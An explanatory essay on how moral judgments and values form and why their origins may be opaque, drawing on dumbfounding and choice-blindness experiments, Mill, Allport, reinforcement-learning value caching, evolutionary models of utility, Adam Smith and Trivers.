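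*Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defends the existence of dumbfounding. Royzman's team had given participants a list of possible reasons and excluded anyone who endorsed one. But people readily agree with a reason someone else supplies, even one they may not have had in mind before. In earlier work, McHugh's group estimated that these criteria wrongly excluded people at a rate of 50%, compared with less than 10% for the group's own stricter criteria. Under the stricter criteria, 17% to 19% of people were still dumbfounded by the story of Julie and Mark.

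The 2023 experiments tested people outside the West. Participants read a story, rated how wrong the behavior in it was and answered three counterarguments. They then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong, it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Only those who chose the last answer were counted as dumbfounded. Among 42 Chinese students who read four stories, 50% gave this answer at least once, as did 49% of 181 Indians and 39% of 253 people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Another 123 Chinese students read only one story, about a laboratory assistant who eats meat from a discarded corpse, and 38% of them were dumbfounded.

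For any single story, the rate was between 9% and 38%. These percentages include people who saw nothing wrong and so had nothing to justify. Of the 123 students, 104 still thought at the end that the assistant had done wrong, and 45% of them could not think of a reason. The effect also extended beyond taboos. In the Indian sample, the story about pushing someone off a bridge to save five others most often left people without a reason.

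These results are uncertain because almost all the participants were students or graduates, and some may have said they had no reason when they had merely lost confidence in one. But people also dislike admitting that they have no reason, which would push the numbers down. Royzman's estimate of nearly zero therefore looks too low, and the 68% who held out against Haidt's interviewer must include many people who had reasons. Most people who condemn something can give a reason for it, but a sizeable minority cannot.

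Being able to give a reason for a judgment does not show that the reason produced it. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, describes a follow-up in which Haidt and a colleague gave half of the participants a distracting task during the interview. The distraction made people more dumbfounded but left their judgments unchanged. If the participants had reached their judgments by careful reasoning, the task would probably have disrupted those too.

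Someone might arrive at a firm moral judgment without reasons because nobody ever gave them any. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, propose that people learn to sort acts into right and wrong as a frequent traveller learns what belongs in a suitcase, by repetition until it becomes automatic. People argue about lying or stealing, and pick up reasons from the arguments. When incest comes up, someone usually says it is wrong, perhaps with a look of disgust, and changes the subject. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject, without debate, a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. A child who grows up among people who behave like this could become certain that incest is wrong without ever hearing why.

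On this account, dumbfounded people never had reasons for their judgments, rather than having forgotten them. The account also predicts that people will be stumped outside morality, and some evidence supports this. In one set of experiments, participants struggled to explain why they had classified an imaginary creature as a cat or as something else. The account further predicts that dumbfounding will appear in many cultures and with many kinds of story, but this does not distinguish it well from its rivals. Haidt's theory that judgments come from quick feelings predicts the same. A judgment learned in this way is not necessarily a bad one, and the philosopher Peter Railton has defended intuitions that people cannot justify.

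### Explaining a choice one never made

People who confabulate, unlike those who are dumbfounded, give an explanation that is false but that they believe. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they mentioned things like softness or colour, and nobody mentioned its position.

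Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three participants who all say they chose a pair of stockings because it was the brightest. Sylvia chose the pair because it looked brightest to her, perhaps because of where it lay. She is mistaken about its brightness but correctly reports why she chose it. Roberto chose the pair because of its position and came up with the brightness afterwards, so he is confabulating. Swati also chose by position, but she mentions brightness because she thinks the experimenter wants a justification for buying the stockings. Bortolotti thinks most participants were probably like Roberto. The experiment does not rule out the other two possibilities, because all three people give the same answer.

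Experiments on "choice blindness" avoid part of this difficulty by asking people to explain a choice they did not make. In the first experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. Participants failed to report 87% of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later study. Some justified their supposed choice by citing features that only the face they had rejected had.

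For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. About half of the participants saw general principles, and the rest saw issues then in the Swedish news. Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page, covering reversed versions of the same statements. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and came off. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked the participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

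Participants noticed slightly fewer than half of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one. Three raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their own earlier opinion at least once. Even when participants had given the most extreme rating possible, they missed almost a third of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral views were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

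This result does not fit easily with Haidt's. His participants kept their judgment when their reasons failed, but many of the people in the park gave reasons for the opposite of their original judgment. Hall and colleagues point out that if people had moral gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. Perhaps people have stronger gut feelings about incest than about email surveillance. If so, we can't learn much about moral judgments in general from either experiment.

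People may also notice the trick without saying so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 41 people to choose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer, which sometimes showed them the one they had rejected. Participants did not mention 138 of the swaps at the time, but correctly identified 115 of them in a later memory test. Their pupils also widened at the swapped pictures, a sign of surprise, whether or not they said anything. Of the ten people who never spoke up, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. In a second experiment, which used black-and-white photographs of faces, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported.

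It is hard to know how far this applies to the moral survey. Someone who notices that their answer has changed may still defend it out of politeness, or because they assume they misread the question, and that would not be confabulation. But the experimenters in the park showed participants the trick afterwards and asked whether they had suspected anything. Participants claimed to have noticed only about 4% of the reversals. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, also reports that switching people's answers in a moral survey can have a lasting effect on their attitudes, which politeness would not explain. Grassi and colleagues would probably say that such people had changed their minds or forgotten their first answer. The 53% figure therefore probably overestimates how many people confabulated, though there is no good way to say by how much.

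People also explain some choices very well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes such as size or kitchen quality. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. For homes, the average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and for films it was 0.57. Earlier studies had usually found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools. The participants also knew their own weights better than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were not just inferring the weights from their own behaviour.

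This result is compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's, although Morris and colleagues see it as a challenge. The people choosing homes were given a list of attributes and only had to say how much each one mattered. Nobody choosing stockings would think to list "position on the table". Similarly, most people already distinguish actions from omissions, but few have ever considered whether a death is a means or a side effect. People seem to explain themselves well when they already regard the thing that influenced them as a possible reason. The choices of homes and films were not moral ones, though, so applying this to moral judgment is only a guess.

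### From reasons to origins

None of these experiments asked people where their values came from. Cushman's participants had to identify what they were responding to in a scenario, Haidt's had to justify a verdict, and Nisbett and Wilson's had to explain a choice they had just made. These abilities differ from each other and from knowing a value's origin. Someone might state the action principle perfectly without knowing how she came to hold it, while someone who can't justify her verdict on Julie and Mark might still remember when her mother first told her what incest was.

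To conclude that the origins of people's values are opaque to them, one must also assume that people know no more about what formed a value years ago than about what produced a judgment they have just made. This is very plausible for some values. The participants were explaining something recent, often with the scenario still in front of them, whereas many values go back to early childhood, which adults remember poorly. Others may go back to natural selection, and for those the experiments are hardly needed, because people can learn about evolution only from evidence outside their own minds.

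The premise is weaker for values that people acquire later in life. We know about our past mainly through memory and what others tell us, and these experiments tested neither. A man who gave up meat after a week's work in a slaughterhouse may know what changed his mind, even if he could not tell Evan's case from Dennis's. He could also be mistaken, since a girlfriend who was already vegetarian may have influenced him more. The work on confabulation gives him a reason not to trust his story just because it seems obvious, since Roberto's explanation presumably seems as obvious to him as Sylvia's does to her.

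An origin also counts as opaque only if the agent cannot state it even after reflection, and most of these participants had only a few minutes to reflect. Some made progress in that time, such as those who worked out the contact principle once they saw two scenarios together. Longer reflection might reveal more about a value's history, but it might equally produce a more elaborate false story.

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in which the researcher creates the cause of a moral judgment and so knows what it is. Cushman and colleagues mention a study by Thalia Wheatley and Haidt that used hypnosis to make people feel disgust. The disgust made their moral judgments harsher, and people who could not find a principled justification confabulated. This is good evidence that people can be wrong about why they condemn something, but the cause was a feeling created for the experiment,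 not years of upbringing. To test a lifelong value in the same way, researchers would need a record from when it was forming, such as interviews with a child and her parents over several years, to compare with the account she gives as an adult.

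## How can a means become an end whose history is lost?

Hardly anyone has a record of how their values formed in childhood, so theories of value formation usually start from simpler cases, such as things people first want as a means and later want for their own sake. Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* (1863) is money. He argues that money is at first no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that people want it only for what it will buy. Yet many come to want it for itself. Their desire to own money is often stronger than their desire to spend it, and it may keep growing while they lose interest in the things it could buy.

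Mill explains this by association. Money helps people get nearly everything else they want, and eventually having it is itself a pleasure. Mill says something similar happens with power, fame and virtue. He thinks people originally had no motive to be virtuous except that virtue led to pleasure and, above all, protected them from pain, but they can come to want it as intensely as anything else. Life would be poor, he says, if people could enjoy only the objects of their "primitive desires". He is warier of the love of money, power and fame, which often makes people harmful to those around them.

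Mill also held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, which seems inconsistent with a miser's desire for money. He answered that once a person loves money for itself, it becomes part of that person's happiness, as music is part of a music lover's. G. E. Moore ridiculed this in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and Moore asked whether the coins were supposed to be part of a pleasant feeling. He accused Mill of breaking down the distinction between means and ends, and of confusing what people desire with what is desirable. This is a good objection to the claim that happiness is the only end, but it doesn't undermine Mill's account of how a means becomes an end. If coins cannot be part of a feeling, then the miser has an end other than pleasure.

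Habit can produce much the same behaviour as wanting something for its own sake. Mill points out that people often go on doing things from habit after they have stopped wanting them, sometimes against their own deliberate preference. A retired clerk may still put on a tie every morning and get nothing out of it. So continuing to pursue a means after it has stopped being useful does not show that it has become an end.

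### Functional autonomy

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) built a theory of personality on changes like the miser's. Many psychologists of the time traced every adult motive to a few instincts. William McDougall derived both a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac and a philanthropist's kindness from the parental instinct. Allport argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer get force from them, just as a tree no longer gets nourishment from its seed. He called the remaining connection "historical, not functional".

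One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. The sailor is now a wealthy banker, but he longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a mother who did not want her son and at first looks after him only because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in old age. She comes to love him through caring for him. He grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him.

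The sailor is weak evidence for Allport's theory, because he may miss something the sea would still give him, such as adventure. The mother is better evidence, since her original motives have disappeared or now count against helping her son. But Allport assumes that caring for her son produced her love, and she might have come to love him anyway.

Allport also cites experiments on animals. In one, W. C. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean them. A month later, the rats were still doing this a great deal, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. In another, rats that had learned a long and difficult path kept using it for a time after they had learned a short and easy one. It would be odd to say that the first rats had come to value scratching, and habit explains both results at least as well as a new end does.

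One objection Allport expected was from behaviourists, who could say that old behaviour persists because new things trigger it. For example, an angler who has always fished on balmy June days may feel like fishing whenever the weather is right. Allport replied that this makes people's interests depend on what they happen to encounter, whereas people with a strong interest seek out things related to it. He cited evidence that people with strong aesthetic interests notice and remember more items about art when they scan a newspaper.

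McDougall asked a more difficult question, which was why the most practised skills don't become the strongest motives if skills can turn into motives. People get dressed thousands of times, but few do it for its own sake. Allport conceded the point and revised the theory, so that a skill drives a person only while it is still imperfect. A child who is learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking, and a scientist never runs out of problems. The revised theory fits scientists, and misers, whose hoards can always grow, but it fits Olson's rats poorly because they were presumably not trying to get better at scratching.

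Forgetting how a motive began does not make it independent, either. Allport mentions the writer W. E. Leonard, who traced an intense phobia to a locomotive that had frightened him early in life, but this did not relieve the phobia. Leonard could explain why he had once been afraid, but not why he still was. A miser may likewise remember exactly when and why he began to save. What a learner stores may help explain how the history could disappear altogether.

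### A number without a history

Allport described how motives change but did not offer much of a mechanism. A possible one comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from rewards. Many of its algorithms store a number for each situation, or "state", that estimates how much reward will follow. Temporal-difference learning revises this number whenever the agent moves from one state to the next:

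$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

*s* is the state the agent is leaving, and *s′* is the state it enters. *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s′*) are the stored estimates of their values, and *r* is the reward the agent receives on the way. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate *α*, also between 0 and 1, determines how far one experience shifts the estimate. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, or how much better or worse things went than the agent expected.

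Suppose a dog hears a bell, sees a bowl, and then eats food with a reward of 1, which ends the trial. Let *α* be 0.5 and *γ* be 0.9, and let the estimated values of the bell and the bowl start at 0. On the first trial, the bell leads to a bowl that has no value yet, so the bell's estimate stays at 0. The bowl leads to food, so its estimate rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. On the second trial, the bell leads to the bowl, which now has value, so the bell's estimate rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. After many trials, the bowl's estimate approaches 1 and the bell's approaches 0.9. If the food then stops coming, both estimates fall.

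| Trial | Bell, while food comes | Bowl, while food comes | Bell, after food stops | Bowl, after food stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 | 0.281 | 0.063 |

The bell has a value of 0.45 after three trials with food, and 0.45 again after three trials without it. The number doesn't show whether the food is still coming, or even that the reward was food. A whistle that always came just before a drink of water with a reward of 0.9 would also end up with a value of 0.9. These are cached values, which are stored estimates of how good something is, with no record of what made it good. According to Singh, Lewis and colleagues in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), learned predictions like these can act as rewards themselves. A dog might then work to hear the bell,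 much as people work for money.

### Rats that stop pressing and rats that do not

Real animals may store more than a cached value. If a rat presses a lever because it expects a certain food and wants that food, it should press less once it finds the food disgusting. If it presses only because pressing has a high cached value, it should keep pressing as before until a few presses have brought it food it no longer wants.

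Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such aversions by injecting rats with lithium chloride after they eat, which makes them ill. The rats were then tested with a lever that produced no food, so they could not learn by tasting the food that pressing was no longer worthwhile. In both experiments, the rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Pressing was still a means to an end for these rats, and they still connected it with the food it had produced.

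Longer training changes the result. In later experiments, rats that had pressed a lever for long enough went on pressing for food they had come to dislike. They may be more like Radioman, who turns on radios without seeing anything good in it, than like the misers they resemble. Collingwood (2025) explains in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain* that experimenters define a habit as a stimulus-response link that does not depend on reward. The test cannot distinguish a rat that has such a habit from one that has stored a high value for pressing, and neither rat necessarily values pressing for its own sake.

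It is uncertain whether long training does the same to people. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* reports five failed attempts to produce inflexible habits in people by overtraining, and found only one published study in which extensive training had affected people's habits. No laboratory can train people for as long as a career at sea, so repetition might still have this effect over decades. But there is little experimental evidence that repetition alone can make a person pursue something regardless of what it leads to.

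### Why a cached value is not yet a terminal value

In the example, the bell lost more than two thirds of its value within four trials of the food stopping. Singh and colleagues note the same pattern in animals, where a stimulus that has become rewarding by being paired with food loses this power unless food often follows it. By this rule, a miser who never spends anything should gradually lose interest in money. For his love of money to last, having it must be rewarding in itself. Mill thought that money does become rewarding in itself, but the equation cannot produce this change because it updates only the estimates *V*, never what counts as a reward *r*.

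A cached value can last if the agent never tests it. Someone who was once bitten by a dog may avoid dogs for the rest of her life, and so never find out that most of them are friendly. Perhaps some phobias persist for this reason. But her fear is still a mistaken estimate of what dogs will do to her, while a terminal value is not an estimate of anything else and so cannot be mistaken in that way.

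In Yudkowsky's model, the utility function *U* contains the terminal values, and expected utilities are calculated from it. In this kind of learner, the reward corresponds to *U*, and the cached values are like stored expected utilities. A new terminal value would therefore require a change in the reward. Experience may sometimes change the reward, as Mill believed, but much of what animals find rewarding is innate.

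### Selection as the designer

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, yet people care about many other things. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that an agent who wanted only descendants would leave more of them than one who also cared about food and sex, provided that it fully understood how the world works. Real people lack that understanding. They cannot learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births, or not quickly enough for it to help, and a brain with inborn knowledge of vitamin A would be very hard to evolve. Selection can much more easily favour people who like carrots a little more, and this works however complicated the benefits of carrots are.

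In their model, an agent has to accept or refuse an option, such as a chance to eat. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and has a probability *p* if the agent accepts and *q* if it refuses. The agent cannot observe these probabilities directly. It estimates them from imperfect signals, which gives it an estimate *δ* of the difference *p* − *q*. It assigns a utility of 1 to success and 0 to failure, and gets an additional utility *y* from the act of eating. It therefore eats if *y* + *δ* is greater than 0. The value of *y* that makes success most likely is the one for which

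$$E[\,p - q \mid \delta = -y\,] = 0$$

This means that when the agent is undecided, eating and refusing should actually be equally good on average. If the agent's estimates are right in these borderline cases, the best *y* is 0, and the agent should eat only to survive. Otherwise, selection favours an agent that likes or dislikes eating for its own sake.

For example, suppose that refusing food always gives a one in three chance of success, but the agent's signal about that chance is pure noise, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knows its chance of success if it eats, which varies evenly over the same range. When this agent thinks the two options are equally good, eating is actually better by one sixth on average. The best *y* is one third, so the agent should enjoy eating a third as much as it values success.

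On this account, selection makes people like something only to the extent that they would otherwise misjudge its usefulness. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people need no special taste for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it. Ignorance of a value's function is then part of why the value exists. If people had understood well enough what food does for them, they could have treated it purely as a means.

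Fears can arise in the same way. Imagine that one in every thousand trips into a snake-infested swamp ends in a deadly bite, and that people see no sign of danger on the other trips. Imagine also that poisonous mushrooms kill two in every thousand people who eat them and make the rest very sick. The mushrooms are more dangerous, but someone who wrongly thinks they are safe will probably get sick and stop eating them, while someone who makes the same mistake about the swamp will keep entering it until a snake kills him. Selection should therefore make people more afraid of snakes than of mushrooms, and the fear of snakes should persist even when people believe that a particular swamp is safe. This might explain why many people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms. However, the numbers are invented, and Samuelson and Swinkels do not test their model against data.

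Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They distinguish an agent's fitness, which measures how well it achieves its designer's goal, from the reward it learns from. They searched for rewards that would lead to higher fitness than the obvious choice of rewarding the agent for fitness itself.

In one simulation, a bird lives for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see the worm only when it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten. The bird learns a model of its surroundings and always plans the best action according to that model, but it cannot remember which corridors it has just checked. The researchers tried different combinations of two rewards, one for eating and one for doing things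 the bird had not done recently in the same place. The table gives the average fitness over 200 simulated lives.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird that cared only about eating did far worse than one that wandered at random. The food-driven bird kept expecting food where it had found some before, and got stuck. The most successful bird cared mainly about novelty, which made it search the corridors systematically. It still needed some reward for eating, or it would have had no reason to eat the worms it found.

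The size of this difference depends on the bird's poor memory. A bird that remembered where it had looked could probably do well with a reward only for eating. The researchers also chose novelty as a candidate because they expected it to help. But real animals have limits too, and Singh and colleagues argue that rewards for things like play and curiosity make up for those limits.

In another simulation, some agents could open boxes throughout their lives, but the boxes contained food only in the second half. Of the 54,000 reward functions tried, the best one rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives playing with empty boxes, which prepared them for when the food appeared, though nothing in the agents represented this function.

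Yudkowsky makes the same point about living things when he says that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness, an idea he takes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A taste for sweetness presumably helped people's ancestors find ripe fruit. Today it leads people to chocolate, and they still like chocolate after learning that it is bad for them. They like sweet things for their own sake, not as a misguided way to get the nutrients in fruit, and they no longer live in the surroundings that made this liking useful.

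Natural selection may have given people general ends that specific attachments satisfy, though it cannot have given anyone a love of a particular ship or a grandmother's watch. Singh and colleagues review evidence that curiosity does not come from hunger or other bodily needs. Children explore very soon after birth, and rats will cross electrified grids to reach unfamiliar places. Unlike the bell, the chance to explore keeps its appeal when no food follows.

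Some of Allport's examples may not show a means becoming an end. He describes students who take a subject to please their parents and become absorbed in it for life. These students may have been curious all along and found a subject that satisfied their curiosity. McDougall would have welcomed this explanation, but it does not follow that the students value their subject only as a means of satisfying curiosity. Curiosity may cause a student to love Roman history for its own sake.

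### Are terminal goals merely early ones?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused. He compares it to sorting genes in the same way. The genes for chlorophyll are so important to plants that they hardly ever change, and other genes evolve in ways that help pass them on. Calling the chlorophyll genes "terminal" and the others "instrumental" would lead to some correct predictions, but evolution doesn't preserve chlorophyll for its own sake. The chlorophyll genes came early, later genes evolved to work with them, and they are now hard to replace without breaking everything that depends on them.

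Ngo believes that human values develop similarly. Children start with a few values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become goals themselves, which give rise to further strategies, and so on. He thinks the result can be described by which goals have power over which others and how easily each could be replaced. This would also explain how a value's history gets lost. Once many other goals depend on a goal, a person has reasons to keep it that are unrelated to why she adopted it, so she can forget the original reason without any practical consequences.

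Some of Ngo's readers objected that this does not match experience. Many people do a job for years without growing to love it, and people sometimes love an activity the first time they try it, even though they weren't trying it for some further purpose. The values that matter most can also arise late. Someone who has a first child at forty may soon care about the child more than about anything from their own childhood. Ngo could reply that what matters is how much depends on a value, and that parents quickly rearrange their lives around a child. That seems true, but it makes the order in which values arise less important than he suggests. It also reverses the usual explanation, since parents rearrange their lives because they love the child.

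Another reader replied that Ngo had only restated the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. This is partly right. Even if every goal began as a strategy for something else, some goals now depend on a belief about what they lead to, and others do not. For example, someone who eats spinach only because it is healthy will stop if they learn it isn't, while someone who likes the taste may also stop eating it but will still like the taste.

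The distinction between terminal and instrumental goals still holds, but it is less tidy than in Yudkowsky's model. If Ngo is right, people have no permanent list of terminal values beneath their other goals, and *U* can describe only what they value at a particular time. Goals can also be more or less terminal, depending on how much would have to change before the person gave them up. Nor do goals have to form a hierarchy. A man may want to marry his boyfriend partly because he thinks marriage will make his boyfriend happy. If he learns that his boyfriend dislikes the idea of marriage, he may still want to marry him and still want him to be happy.

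We can still find out whether a person values something for its own sake now, even if he has forgotten why he first wanted it. Suppose a miser hears that his coins will soon stop being legal tender. If he rushes to the bank to exchange them, he probably cares about what they can buy, or at least about having money that could buy something. If he stays at home and keeps counting them, he has come to value the coins themselves.

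## How can moral sentiments serve a system that the person who feels them does not see?

A miser's love of coins outlives its usefulness, but some feelings may be useful in ways that the people who have them never notice. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), compares such feelings to the wheels of a watch. The wheels turn exactly as needed to show the hour, and could do no better if they intended to. Yet we attribute the intention to the watchmaker, not to the wheels or the spring that drives them.

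Smith distinguishes efficient causes, which make something happen, from final causes, which are the ends it serves. Blood circulates because of physical processes in the body, and its circulation serves to keep the animal alive, but nobody supposes that the blood intends this. Smith thinks that we keep the two kinds of cause apart when we explain bodies but confuse them when we explain minds. If a feeling leads people to do what a wise person would have recommended, they assume that their own wisdom led them to it.

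### Resentment and justice

Smith applies this to punishment. He says a society could survive without affection among its members, much as merchants can deal with each other for mutual advantage, but not if its members were always ready to injure each other. Resentment, which Smith calls "the safeguard of justice and the security of innocence," helps prevent this. Victims want to strike back, onlookers sympathise with them, and offenders learn to fear both. Remorse also discourages injury, because an offender who imagines how others see him comes to hate himself.

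Smith observes that nearly everyone hates fraud and injustice, though few people have ever thought about what society needs. He is answering the usual view of his day, that people approve of punishment because they see that society needs it. He also compares the punishment of a sentry with that of a murderer. The laws of war punished a sentry with death for falling asleep, which could get a whole army killed. A humane person may accept that this is necessary, but he has to steel himself to do so and would be glad to see the sentry saved. The same person would be furious if a murderer escaped.

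The difference is probably due to the sentry having meant no harm. This explanation supports Smith, because resentment would then depend on what the offender did and intended, not on what the punishment would achieve. Smith adds that people hope unpunished crimes will be punished after death, where nobody alive can learn from the example.

Smith accepts that people sometimes think about usefulness. When a murderer is about to hang, onlookers begin to pity him, and they may have to remind themselves that mercy to the guilty is cruelty to the innocent. People also appeal to the good of society when somebody mocks morality, because "I detest that" sounds like a weak argument. Here Smith anticipates Haidt's view that people often judge first and look for respectable reasons afterwards.

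The comparison with a watch is limited because an angry man, unlike a wheel, has an aim. He wants the offender to suffer and be sorry, and his actions also keep society together. Smith's argument therefore shows that a sentiment can have a function its owner does not intend, not that people act blindly.

### Does the watch need a watchmaker?

Scholars disagree about how much of this depends on God. Denis (2005), in *The Invisible Hand of God in Adam Smith*, thinks that Smith's whole system depends on him. He collects passages in which Smith describes a benevolent God who runs the universe as a machine for producing as much happiness as possible, and who chooses human feelings to serve that end. Smith wrote some of these passages in the last year of his life, so he did not outgrow these opinions.

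AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Religion* (2020) argues that wherever Smith credits God with some feature of human nature, he also explains what it is good for in terms an atheist could accept. It adds that Smith never argues that a feature is so well designed that only God could have made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy* reads him as giving moral grounds for faith, as Kant later did, but never quite asserting that God exists.

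Denis may well be right about what Smith believed. But the claim that people punish out of resentment rather than calculation is about psychology, and the sleeping sentry illustrates it equally well whether or not God exists. Smith needs a designer, or a substitute for one, only to claim that people feel resentment because it protects society. Showing that society would collapse without resentment does not show that resentment exists in order to protect it.

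Natural selection is the obvious substitute for Smith's God, and Denis considers an evolutionary mechanism of this kind in his conclusion. But Smith's God wants people to be happy, whereas selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, even if it makes people miserable. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Resentment* (2019) also points out that resentment can drive people to revenge that they themselves think wrong.

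### Trading favours

Biologists make a similar distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations. In 1961, Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had flown south on a particular night in August. The proximate explanation is that the bird's body responded to shortening days and a turn to cold weather. The ultimate explanation is that warblers eat insects, which are scarce there in winter, so birds that left in time had more descendants than birds that stayed. The warbler doesn't need to know anything about winter. Like Smith's final cause, an ultimate explanation accounts for a behavior by its benefit, but it refers to benefits in the past and doesn't require anyone to have intended them.

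*The Evolution of Moral Cognition* argues that because no mind could work out which actions will leave the most descendants, evolved mechanisms give people moral intuitions about how to treat others, much as they give people a taste for carrots.

The biologist Robert Trivers made the best-known proposal about moral sentiments in 1971. W. D. Hamilton had already explained why animals help relatives, who share their genes, and Stevens and Duque (2016) credit Trivers with an explanation of helping that doesn't require shared genes. Trivers imagined a drowning man who has a one in two chance of dying unless someone jumps in. A rescuer saves him nineteen times out of twenty, and otherwise they both drown. If this happens only once, the rescuer gains nothing from taking the risk. But if each man rescues the other once, both have exchanged a one in two chance of dying for a chance of about one in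 ten.

A man who accepts a rescue and never returns it does better still. Trivers called the exchange of such favours "reciprocal altruism", and argued that it can evolve only if helpers avoid wasting their help on cheats. He thought that several sentiments make this possible:

- **Gratitude** makes people want to return a favour, especially one that cost the helper a lot.
- **Guilt** makes cheats want to make amends before their partner gives up on them.
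- **Moralistic anger** stops people from going on helping a cheat, and gives the cheat a reason to change.

The evidence for gratitude includes an experiment by Dean Pruitt in which students repaid a partner more generously for giving them 80% of $1 than for giving them 20% of $4. Both gifts were worth 80 cents, but the first cost the partner a larger share of what he had. Trivers would expect this, because the share a partner gives up shows how much he is willing to sacrifice to help. However, students who had learned that it's the thought that counts would do the same.

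Trivers also cited an experiment on people who had been led to break an expensive machine. They were more willing than others to volunteer for a painful experiment, but only if someone had found out what they had done. This fits the idea that guilt repairs relationships, since a secret offence does not yet threaten any. But the volunteers may just have been protecting their reputations, and people also feel guilty about things that nobody will ever discover.

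Moralistic anger is easier to observe. In a 2002 experiment, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put students in groups of four and let each student keep money or pay it into a fund that benefited the whole group. The students could then pay to fine one another. The groups changed every round so that nobody met the same person twice or could gain from getting a cheat to contribute more. Even so, 84% of the students paid to punish someone at least once.

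Smith would not have been surprised by the result, but it is awkward for Trivers, who explains anger by its later benefits to the angry person. Trivers could reply that our ancestors rarely dealt with people they would never meet again, so selection did not make anger depend on whether another meeting was likely. Others think people who reward cooperation and punish cheats, even when doing so leaves them worse off, could spread for a different reason. In mathematical models with conditions plausible for early humans, a few such people can establish themselves in a selfish population. Fehr and Gächter's results fit both explanations.

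Smith and Trivers also seem to disagree about ingratitude. Smith says that it deserves disapproval but not punishment, and that forcing a man to repay a kindness would be worse than his failure to repay it. If moralistic anger evolved to enforce the return of favours, as Trivers proposes, we might expect ingratitude to be its main target. But a helper can also protect himself by refusing to help again, and Smith agrees that people who never show kindness should live among others "as in a great desert."

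Reciprocity does not always require human feelings. Stevens and Duque describe an experiment with 32 pairs of flycatchers, small birds that gather to harass predators. The birds tended to help neighbours who had recently helped them, but not those who had failed to. Nobody knows whether a flycatcher feels anything like gratitude, so the result supports Trivers's theory about exchange more than his theory about moral sentiments.

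### Rules that nobody understands

People also inherit rules from those around them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that we follow many rules, such as respecting property and keeping promises, without knowing what they do for us. In his view, nobody designed these rules. Groups that happened to adopt them prospered, grew and attracted imitators, so the rules now reflect more experience than any one person could have. Hayek concluded that people should be slow to discard a rule just because they cannot see its point.

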